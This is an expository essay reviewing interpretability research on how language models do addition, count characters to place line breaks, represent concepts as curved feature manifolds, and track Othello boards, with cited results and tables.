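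The proof assumes that the neurons compute waves. To support this assumption, McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, and the networks kept their accuracy across a wide range of training settings. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) offers a similar hypothesis, treating Clock and Pizza as two ways of computing the same map from a pair of angles to their sum. But a description that covers both methods no longer predicts that a Pizza network will perform poorly on opposite numbers.

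Earlier analyses of networks trained on modular multiplication found that they used every frequency, with no visible pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of coordinates. When p is prime, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of some fixed base modulo p, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. With p = 7 and base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, a few frequencies are enough to describe the network's method, which is another clock. Neurons that look unrelated may therefore be parts of one compact method for which nobody has yet found the right coordinates.

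### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock in general-purpose models. They tested three models on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, with some instructions in the prompt. GPT-J solved 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B solved 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B solved 98.0%. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B did far better than in Nikankin's tests, which used larger numbers and bare equations.

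In GPT-J, the vectors for different numbers contained strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, and one direction along which numbers up to 99 lay roughly on a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a wave of period 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base ten. Their formula for the vector of a number a is

helix(a) = C × [ a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ]

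where C is a fitted matrix that turns these nine values into a vector of the model's full width. The number 17 is halfway round the first circle, two fifths of the way round the second, seven tenths round the third and 17 hundredths round the last. A single circle plus a line would trace an ordinary helix. With four circles the shape is harder to picture, but the name stuck.

To test whether the model uses this shape, the paper gives it a′ + b, replaces its vector for a′ with the fitted helix(a), and measures how much the logit of a + b rises. For comparison, it also patches in the model's full vector for a, and a version of that vector that keeps only the nine directions in which the vectors vary most. These directions come from PCA, a standard method that assumes nothing about circles. The table shows the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J.

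| Task | Full vector | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a divided by 5, whole part | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the full effect and clearly outperforms PCA. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come merely from having nine adjustable dimensions. PCA does better on the last three tasks, so the model's representations of numbers have some structure that the helix doesn't capture.

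Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read it and raise the logit of the answer. The evidence for this division is that helix(a + b) fits the MLP outputs increasingly well from layer 14 to layer 18, and those outputs affect the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19, the fit worsens and the outputs affect the answer more directly.

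The researchers also ablated all but 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and the model still solved 80% of the prompts. They modelled the pre-activation input to each remaining neuron as a sum of linear and periodic functions of a, b and a + b, with the same four periods. Each fit uses 27 numbers in place of the neuron's 4,096 input weights. With the fitted inputs, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real ones.

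### How a wave becomes a rule

These neuron fits suggest how the trigonometric account and the bag of heuristics could describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron's input is a single wave in the sum s = a + b, minus a threshold:

input = A cos(2π(s − m)/T) − h

The wave has period T and peaks at m. The neuron fires when its input is positive, which happens when the cosine exceeds h/A. So it fires when s is close enough to m, counting distance around a circle of length T:

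distance from s to m < (T/2π) × arccos(h/A)

Everything now depends on T, m and the threshold. For sums up to 198, a few choices give the following rules.

| Period T | Peak m | h/A | Sums that activate the neuron | The same neuron as a heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | All even sums | Result is even |
| 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3, 8, 13, 18, … | Remainder 3 on division by 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.9 | 8, 18, 28, … | Last digit is 8 |
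| 10 | 8 | 0.5 | 7–9, 17–19, 27–29, … | Last digit is 7, 8 or 9 |
| 100 | 65 | 0.55 | 50–80 and 150–180 | Result is in a range |

The same calculation works for a wave in a or b alone, which gives a rule about one operand. In this account, the many last-digit neurons form a single family and differ only in where the wave peaks and how high the threshold is. The account also explains where the input to such a rule comes from, since a neuron can get it from the helix of a + b with only a weighted sum of the helix's coordinates.

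The waves also combine the way the heuristics in a bag do. Suppose each circle, with period T, adds cos(2π(c − 95)/T) to the score of every candidate answer c to 36 + 59.

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 93 or 97 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
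| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |

The 195 in the last row ties with the right answer, so the model needs the line as well as the circles. Among nearby numbers, the two that are off by exactly ten score closest to the right answer. GPT-J's mistakes follow this pattern. In a blog post about the work, Subhash Kantamneni reports that 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Low answers were probably more common because the model's logits tend to be higher for smaller numbers.

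The pattern of errors fits both accounts, since a model with reliable last-digit rules and imprecise range rules would make the same mistakes. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the last digit and one for the rough size, could also consist of short and long waves.

Some heuristics fit the derivation badly. Waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 don't produce a rule about remainders on division by 3, 7 or 13. The neuron formula has no term for a − b, so it has no simple way to express "both operands are equal", and the division neurons that promote a few unrelated results don't look like waves. Range heuristics fit partially. Neuron 12439 in Llama3-8B responds to subtraction results between 150 and 180, but a neuron that followed a pure wave of period 100 would also respond to results between 50 and 80. Adding a rising line could suppress the lower range, but it would then favour results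 between 250 and 280.

The trigonometric account also risks being circular, because enough waves can reproduce any pattern over a limited range of numbers. It is informative only because it uses so few periods and because patching experiments support them.

### The missing step

The case for the Clock is weakest at its central step. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that helices for a and b go into layers 14 to 18 and that a helix for a + b comes out. They suspect that the MLPs use the identity for cos(a + b), but they could not isolate that computation. A lookup table could produce the same result. For example, a hundred neurons, one for each pair of last digits, could each write the correct position on the period-10 circle. The inputs and outputs would look just as trigonometric, even though the model had done no trigonometry. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that such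 entries can exist.

The evidence is also uneven across models. Most of the detailed analysis concerns GPT-J, which gets a fifth of these sums wrong. Llama3.1-8B is by far the best of the three models at addition, but the helix of a + b matters less in it than in the other two. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed separately from its input, make other methods easier. They accept that the Clock could be one method in an ensemble, and Kantamneni writes in a post that language models likely combine several algorithms.

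### Six months after August

A later study of Llama-3.1-8B supplies part of the missing step. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, so the model could have moved six places round the circle instead. Goodfire, an interpretability company that took part in the study, describes the mechanism in its plain-language account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, as an addition module that several tasks share.

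The model's errors suggest that it does not add months by moving around a circle, where passing December should be no harder than passing June. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but its accuracy fell to 55% when the sum was larger.

Patching provides stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues trained a search procedure to find a few directions in the model's activity that carry the answer, then copied the activity along those directions from a month question into a plain addition problem. When the activity came from "six months after August", the model usually answered 14, which is 8 + 6. Questions with the same month as their answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. Even when the model had named the wrong month, patching produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. Many of the model's errors therefore arise when it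 converts the sum into a month.

The model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. A representation with periods up to 100 would produce this error if nothing else determined the hundreds digit, just as 95 and 195 tie in the table of votes. Feucht and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the month questions never require the model to represent the hundreds.

Much of the addition happens in the MLP of layer 18, mostly in 28 neurons, or 0.2% of that layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. The added errors were mainly on problems with two large numbers, so some neurons with long periods probably contribute but aren't among the 28. The other layers worked normally in both tests, so these neurons are one stage of the computation.

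The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group responds to one period and writes to the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the period-5 neurons together point to 2 on their circle, because 18 + 4 = 22, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. The period-10 neurons compute the same sum on the period-10 circle.

Llama's gated neurons can also multiply, which the Clock identity requires. One period-5 neuron has a gate that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five and a second set of input weights that responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 when divided by five, and its activity is the product of the two. The period-5 group has only six neurons, while a table for addition modulo 5 has 25 entries, yet the neurons' outputs add up to a vector pointing in roughly the right direction for each sum. That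 favours overlapping waves over separate lookup rules, even though this neuron on its own looks like the table entry for 0 + 1. On the hours task, about 17 of the 28 neurons divide the two inputs between their two sets of weights in this way. All 28 mix the inputs on plain addition, the task that matters most here, so the evidence for multiplication is weakest there.

Two of the neurons form the period-2 group. One fires when the sum is odd, and the other only when both inputs are even. Nikankin's procedure would probably label them as parity heuristics. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just these two, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours. The table of votes predicts this shift, because without the period-2 column, 95's lead over 94 and 96 shrinks from 2.88 to 0.88.

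The steering results are less convincing. The researchers set the circles to the positions of a chosen sum and checked whether the model named the matching month. On average it did, but only after they made the circles ten times their natural size, and steering had little effect on some questions. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The weekday results are also still puzzling. The 28 neurons matter for weekdays, but the patching results make sense only if Monday counts as 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0.

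The circles seem to survive further training. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) repeated the measurements on fine-tuned versions of the same model and found that the base-10 circles had become sharper.

### Telling waves from rules

Feucht and colleagues describe their neurons by period, but they did not compare that description with Nikankin's heuristic labels on new sums. The periods alone don't show which description is better, because heuristics can produce them too. A rule that applies only to results ending in 8 repeats every ten numbers, and it can be broken down into waves with periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. A collection of such rules would therefore produce periods of 10, 5 and 2, three of the periods that researchers have taken as signs of trigonometry. Unlike smooth waves, it would also produce periods of 10/3 and 2.5, but Feucht and colleagues' probes covered only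 whole-number periods.

The digit circuits that Baeumel and colleagues found provide another test of the accounts. If short waves determine the last digit and long waves give only a smooth estimate of size, then changing the last digit should make the model output the nearest number with the new ending. In the swap that turned 578 into 573, the model kept the tens digit, as expected if separate circuits handle each digit. But 573 and 583 are equally close to 578, so smooth waves could also produce 573.

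A cleaner test would insert a units digit of 9 into a problem whose answer is 571. The model would tend to answer 569 if it used waves and 579 if it used separate digit circuits. The main swap experiments don't separate these outcomes because Baeumel and colleagues tracked only answers that mixed digits from the two original answers, which would usually exclude 569.

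## Can a family of narrow features be described as one curve?

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would distinguish waves from rules as explanations of how models do addition. Researchers have got further with counting, where they have described one task both as a set of narrow features and as a geometric shape. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and source code.

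Suppose lines can hold 40 characters and the current one, "dedicated to the proposition that all", has 37. The next word, "men", needs four with its space, so it has to go on a new line. A person can see this on the page, but a model receives only tokens, which don't include a character count. It has to count the characters since the last line break, infer the line width from earlier lines, calculate the remaining space, and compare that with the length of the next word. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Claude predicted the line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

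### Ten features and one curve

Gurnee and colleagues began with a dictionary of ten million features and found ten that track the character count. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activates both. The ranges widen as the count rises. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons in animal brains that fire when the animal is in a particular place.

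The researchers also averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150, and found that six directions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages. Joined in order, the averages form a twisting curve. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold, because each position on it stands for a value. The ten features look like another collection of range heuristics when listed one by one, but they also mark points along this curve, and combining the two or three active ones closely approximates the points in between.

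Every step of the task has a description of each kind.

| Step | As features | As geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Count the characters so far | Ten features, each active over a range of counts | A curve in six dimensions |
| Infer the line width | Features at line breaks, each active over a range of widths | A second curve |
| Work out the room left | Features active at particular distances from the limit | One curve rotated onto the other |
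| Check the next word | Features active when the word is too long for the room left | A flat boundary between words that fit and words that don't |

### Why the curve ripples

The curve is a compromise between representing the count in one dimension and using 150. It needs only a few dimensions, and it gives neighbouring counts similar vectors and distant counts dissimilar ones. A model could instead use a straight line, with a longer vector for a higher count. But to keep 150 counts distinguishable, the longest vector would have to be far longer than the shortest, and the network removes most differences in length when it rescales its vectors before each block. A separate perpendicular direction for every count would avoid that problem but require 150 dimensions.

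Packing the counts into so few dimensions produces ripples. To see why, place the counts around a circle and let θ be the angle between two of them. With unlimited dimensions, the similarity of their vectors could fall from 1 to 0 and stay there. With five dimensions, the best approximation to a very narrow peak consists of a constant and two waves:

similarity(θ) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This equals 1 when θ is 0, falls to 0 at 72° and −0.25 near 104°, then climbs back to 0.2 at 180°. The vectors therefore turn away from each other and partly back again as the count rises, which gives the curve its ripples. Gurnee and colleagues found this rebound in Claude's vectors and also produced it in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its near neighbours and repels the rest.

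These waves appear because the model packs an ordered quantity into a small space, and unlike most of the waves in the number helix, they are unrelated to base ten. Waves in a model's activity are therefore weak evidence that it calculates with trigonometry unless researchers also show what later layers do with them.

### Comparing the count with the width

An attention head multiplies the current position's vector by one matrix and the vectors of earlier positions by another, and attends most to the position where the two results match best. Some of Claude's heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, match the character count at the current token with the line width represented at an earlier line break. Their matrices rotate one quantity's curve onto the other's with a small offset, so that a count of 45, for example, lines up with a width of 50. The head then attends strongly to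 the line break whenever the count is slightly below the width.

The same rotation works for every width, so this step is closer to a compact algorithm than anything in the list of features. The model needs more than a straight line for this step, because on a line the head could only multiply the count by the width, and the product would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the limit.

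One boundary head is not precise enough on its own, since its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Two other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and their outputs change most over other distances. Together, the three outputs trace a curve in two dimensions on which the distances are evenly spaced. After finding the first head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there would be more, because a single head can't add much curvature to its output.

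Near the end of the network, the room left on the line and the next word's length vary along almost perpendicular directions. When the model adds the two vectors, a flat boundary separates the combinations that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time. Some errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

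### Rough estimates that add up to a count

The mechanism that produces the count is much less tidy. Claude uses many attention heads, each of which makes a rough estimate. Gurnee and colleagues sketch how a single head could instead write a vector whose length is proportional to the number of characters.

A head in the first layer attends to the last line break for the first s tokens of a line. After that, it spreads its attention over as many as r recent tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so the head promotes character counts near 4s while it attends to the line break and near 4(s + r) once it stops. It then corrects the estimate up or down if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. With s = 4 and r = 8, the two estimates are 16 and 48 characters. Without the correction, this head would promote 48 whether the line so far was 60 or 120 characters long.

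That makes it a heuristic in the sense used for arithmetic neurons. The heads have different values of s and r, so they are informative about different parts of the line. Five first-layer heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads over the first two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads use token lengths and also refine the first layer's estimate. After these heads, probes trained to read the count are still typically off by about five characters.

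The same computation therefore uses both heuristics and geometry. Rough estimates add up to a curve, and the boundary heads then apply a general operation to it. A researcher could reasonably report a bag of heuristics after examining only the first layer, or an algorithm after examining only the boundary heads.

### Interventions and misleading inputs

To test whether Claude uses the six-dimensional space, the researchers removed it from the activity of an early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. The researchers also altered the character count in one example. Its lines held 50 characters, the current line had 42, and the next word, "aluminum.", needed ten, including the space before it. Claude correctly predicted a line break. When the researchers replaced the part of the vector that represents 42 with the average for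 a different count, the prediction changed with the substituted count.

These experiments show that the space encodes the count, but not that the curve is a better description than the ten features. The features reconstruct nearly the same vectors as the curve, so intervening on one also intervenes on the other. The rotation in the boundary heads' weights is better evidence for the curve.

The researchers then used their analysis to build inputs that mislead the model. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in git diffs (records of changes to code). In a diff, the text to be counted may start after that marker instead of at the line break. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, without changing the line's length, disrupted the prediction. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect. A few had a large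 effect, and most of these looked like code or delimiters. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

This weakness comes from a rule about where to start counting that is useful in diffs but wrong in ordinary prose. The weakness would not have been predictable from the curve alone, so a full explanation of line breaking would have to include such rules as well as the geometry.

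### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the extra complication of describing a computation in small pieces when a simpler description exists. They regard the feature description as true and as an achievement in itself, but think it has more parts and interactions than necessary. If ten features represent the count and another ten the width, describing a boundary head in terms of features could take 100 interactions, one for each pair. The same head can be described geometrically as rotating one curve by a fixed offset.

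Treating the features as one curve shortens the description mainly by simplifying their interactions. The curve itself is not especially short to write down, since 150 points in six dimensions take 900 coordinates. A formula made of a few waves would be shorter. Such waves account for at most 10% less of the variation than the best possible directions, but they don't capture how the features' ranges widen at higher counts.

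Finding the geometry also took a lot of work. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching without a dictionary and made little progress. They hadn't yet separated the character count from the line width, and they didn't expect the width to appear only at line breaks. They learned what to look for from the features. They warn that the geometric method is slow and suits quantities that a researcher can name and vary, such as a count. They relied on features alone for the parts of the task that depend on meaning, including the choice of the next word. They also didn't determine how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

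### Looking for the curve in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so others can't repeat the experiments on the same model. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), researchers at the technology company T-Tech looked for the curve in five families of open models. They used 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives the share of line breaks each model predicted, the accuracy of the best probe for the count, and the variation that three directions captured at that probe's layer.

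| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe (R²) | Variation in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across sizes | 0.36 | 79% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 94% |

Llama3.1-8B also has a smooth curve, and three directions capture 97% of its variation. Size doesn't explain the differences between models, since Pythia-410m far outperforms the largest GPT-2. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more. In every model tested, the count was easiest to read in somewhat deeper layers than in Claude, usually layers 3 to 6. All of this evidence is correlational.

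*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* adds causal tests on Llama-3.1-8B. The error in these tests is the number of characters between the model's first predicted line break and the line limit. With a limit of 150 characters, removing the three main directions of the character count at layer 5 raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. The model therefore uses a compact representation of the count.

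The evidence that the model uses a helix is weaker. Todd, Haklay and colleagues fitted an ideal helix with its own three directions, and removing those directions had little effect at widths up to 150. Training the model to match the helix reduced the average error over all widths from 13.5 characters to 7.3, but training it to represent the count on a plain linear scale reduced the error almost as much, to 7.9. Copying the sharpened helix from the trained model into the original reduced the error only to 12.9, so the training must also have changed something else.

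The fitted helix also depends on the range of counts. It makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character limit of the text used to fit it. It explains 69% of the variation in the relevant directions for counts up to 150, but only 18% when the range extends to 300. The curve doesn't begin a second turn in those directions. A short wave formula can therefore describe the sampled counts without holding for all larger ones. The period-10 circles for numbers, by contrast, repeat many times within the range tested.

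Models also struggle with larger counts in other tasks. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra studied two models with around 30 billion parameters and found that neighbouring high counts lie three to six times closer together than neighbouring low ones. The count could be read from the models' activity even when they answered incorrectly, so their errors seem to come from crowding on the curve and from difficulty in reading it.

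Some evidence suggests that models reuse the mechanism. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, isolated a circuit in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that compares the current position with a target length. They began with sentences that had to have a fixed length and end in a given word, and found the same geometric pattern as in Claude. They then found that the model uses the circuit in various other tasks, including some that never state the target length.

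### How dictionaries cut curves into pieces

Curves also appear outside counting. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found circles for months and weekdays, an early sign that some features need more than one direction. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares such circles in Llama 3.1 8B with the model's output probabilities. Distances along the internal curve closely track how much the probabilities change. Other concepts need a surface. According to *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026), Mistral Large 2 represents stars on a sphere that matches their positions in the night sky.

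If such shapes are common, a dictionary may list many features for what is one object in the model. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, so a dictionary can score better by covering a circle with ever narrower arcs, which researchers call tiling. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained dictionaries on points from a circle and found that the score kept improving slightly as the number of features grew into the dozens.

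A large dictionary could then spend its capacity on common curves and miss rarer features. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when the dictionary gives it n entries. If β is smaller than α, the number of different features that a dictionary with N entries finds grows only as

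D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single very common manifold, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

It is unclear whether real dictionaries behave this way. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in strength as well as position, which is more realistic, the dictionaries stopped at about two entries per dimension. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided Claude's character count into very similar ranges, which also counts against endless tiling. There was some splitting, however. Three features covered roughly the same range of counts, but one responded more strongly to long lines and another to positions near the limit.

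Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that splitting is unavoidable under some conditions. If a dictionary may use only one direction at a time to reconstruct a circle, halving the allowed error doubles the minimum number of directions it needs. The proof assumes that the feature's values fill a region of their space. The character count instead follows a thin curve in six dimensions, so the result doesn't directly apply to it.

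### Finding curves without naming the variable

Several methods from 2026 search for manifolds without requiring researchers to specify a quantity in advance. Dalili and Mahdavi changed the dictionary so that its basic unit is a small group of directions. In Mistral-7B, an ordinary dictionary had 77 features that responded to the names of months, while theirs had eight groups that did. The most important group contained all twelve months as a ring in calendar order. In tests on GPT-2, their dictionaries reconstructed the model's activity less accurately than ordinary ones. Goodfire has developed a similar approach, block-sparse featurizers, and applied it to vision models.

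Another approach keeps the ordinary dictionary and groups its features afterwards. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of dictionary on Llama3.1-8B, and none represented a manifold with a compact set of features. On the curve for years, most learned some features for the last digit, active every ten years, and others for the decade. Claude's addition shows the same division between last digit and rough size.

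To group the features, Bhalla and colleagues borrowed the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each feature i gets a value sᵢ of +1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, and the method fits

P(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The term hᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to occur together and negative if they exclude each other. Features that cover different parts of one curve often exclude each other, so strong couplings of either sign suggest that they belong together. Comparing the directions of features did not reveal the groups, because two parts of the same curve can point in quite different directions.

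The method recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one that nobody had been looking for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. But the researchers compared the grouping measures on only three known manifolds, with three features each. They also call the method a workaround. It finds candidate groups, but someone still has to work out what each group represents and whether the model computes with its shape.

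### Families with no known curve

Not every family of related features forms a compact curve. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that representations of emotions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B have a generally diffuse geometry. Part of that geometry varies with how pleasant and how intense an emotion is, and this part curves slightly, but the paper reports no conclusive evidence that a few dimensions are enough to describe the representations.

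Some of the arithmetic heuristics, such as the multiples-of-13 neuron, also don't fit any known shape, though better coordinates might reveal one. Other families may have no such shape. Counts, months and star positions have an order or a layout that a model can copy, but the American states have no natural order that would let a short formula produce their capitals. A model that names those capitals has to store the pairs in some form, and an explanation of how it does so has to list them.

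## Do models trained on board games hold the rules of the game or many local patterns?

The rules of a board game, unlike the list of state capitals, fit in a few sentences. A network trained on records of moves could in principle learn those rules, which makes board games a good place to look for a compact algorithm. Researchers have studied Othello most closely. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must enclose one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the enclosed discs then change colour. A player with no such move misses a turn, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

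Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games whose moves were legal but random. The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and 25 million parameters, far fewer than Llama3-8B. Its input is a list of squares such as "D3, E3", and each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc has its own token. Its training data included neither board states nor the rules. Because the moves were random, it learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones.

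### The board inside the model

The trained model's first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was still 0.02% on games outside its training data.

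Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict the state of each square from the model's activity. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" got at least 20% of squares wrong, only slightly better than the same kind of probe did on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, so they concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

The difficulty came from the choice of labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and the probes reached 99.6% accuracy. To get "black" from "mine", a probe also needs to know whose turn it is, and no single weighted sum can combine the two. The computation looked complicated until researchers found the right coordinates,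 as with modular multiplication.

To check that the model uses this board, both groups changed one square of it in the model's activity and compared the model's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activity step by step until their probe reported the new board, while Nanda and colleagues just added a vector to the activity. The table gives the average number of moves that the model wrongly included or left out.

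| Edit | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li: one square, board reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li: one square, board unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda: change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row is especially strong evidence because no sequence of legal moves leads to those boards, so the model can't have learned its answers from examples. Othello-GPT therefore has a world model, which here means an internal representation of the board that it uses to predict moves.

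*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven language models, some of which were already trained on ordinary text. It reports that the models' internal representations can be aligned with one another with up to 99% accuracy. This suggests that different models learn similar board layouts, but it doesn't measure how accurately a probe can read individual squares.

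The accuracy of the model's internal board depends on the training games. Li and colleagues also trained a model on only about 112,000 championship games. Its top predicted move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even the best probes misread 9.4% of the board's squares. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes later tests by Vafa and colleagues, in which a championship-trained model predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another opening that led to the same board. A model that relied only on an accurate board would make the same predictions after both openings.

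### Who owns a square

The model could compute the state of the board with a compact algorithm or with many heuristics. Working out which squares are empty is easy, since a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares have appeared in the game, and Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy directly after those heads.

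Ownership is harder to work out, because a disc can change colour many times. The research note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces a small part of this computation. It belongs to a 2024 project whose researchers tried to reverse-engineer the whole network and concluded that it probably uses a bag of independent heuristics. Their worked example concerns A4, a square on the edge of the board, and the three squares next to it in a line running inwards:

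If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are not blank, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

Here "theirs" means the player who has just moved, because the network represents the board from the next player's perspective. The rule makes sense because a disc on A4 often encloses discs along that line.

Neuron 421 in layer 1, the second of eight layers, carries out the rule. A neuron in layer 0 that responds when A4 has just been played helps activate it. Another neuron in layer 0 suppresses neuron 421 if B4 is still blank, using information from three attention heads. The note doesn't trace how the model checks C4.

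A move to A4 can also enclose discs along the edge or a diagonal and leave B4 and C4 unchanged, but the rule doesn't check for this case. In a sample of 50 games, the neuron correctly did not fire in all six where B4 or C4 was blank when A4 was played. It fired wrongly in seven others, where at least one of those squares belonged to the next player. Later layers corrected all seven mistakes. The right owner was clear in layer 1 in one game and became clear in layer 3 or 4 in the other six.

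This neuron's rule is a heuristic in the strict sense, since it is usually right and depends on other parts of the network to override it when it is wrong. It is also local, because it doesn't apply elsewhere on the board, even though the same reasoning would hold for any square on the edge.

The rule also has limited influence. In one game, the network's estimate for C4 moved from undecided to "theirs" between two layers, and the rule accounted for 20% to 25% of that shift. The idea that the network computes the whole board with rules like this is an extrapolation from a few cases. One piece of evidence for it is that the estimates for many squares go up and down repeatedly over the first five layers, as they would if fallible rules were overriding each other.

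### Neurons for legal moves

Once the model has represented the board, it has to find the legal moves. A move is legal if a line of the opponent's discs runs from the empty square to one of the player's own discs. Counting every starting square, direction and length separately gives 1,036 such patterns, 672 along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals.

The 2024 project looked for neurons that detect these patterns and scored each by F1, which is 1 only if the neuron is active on every board that contains one of its patterns and on no other board. Across 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99, and each responded only to patterns that make one particular move legal. Those in layers 4, 5 and 6 cover 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns, and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raises the coverage to 90.6%.

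These percentages probably understate the coverage, because the total of 1,036 patterns includes 76 for moves to the four centre squares, which are never empty. If none of the covered patterns is among those 76, the neurons cover about 81% of the patterns that can matter in a game, or 98% at the looser threshold.

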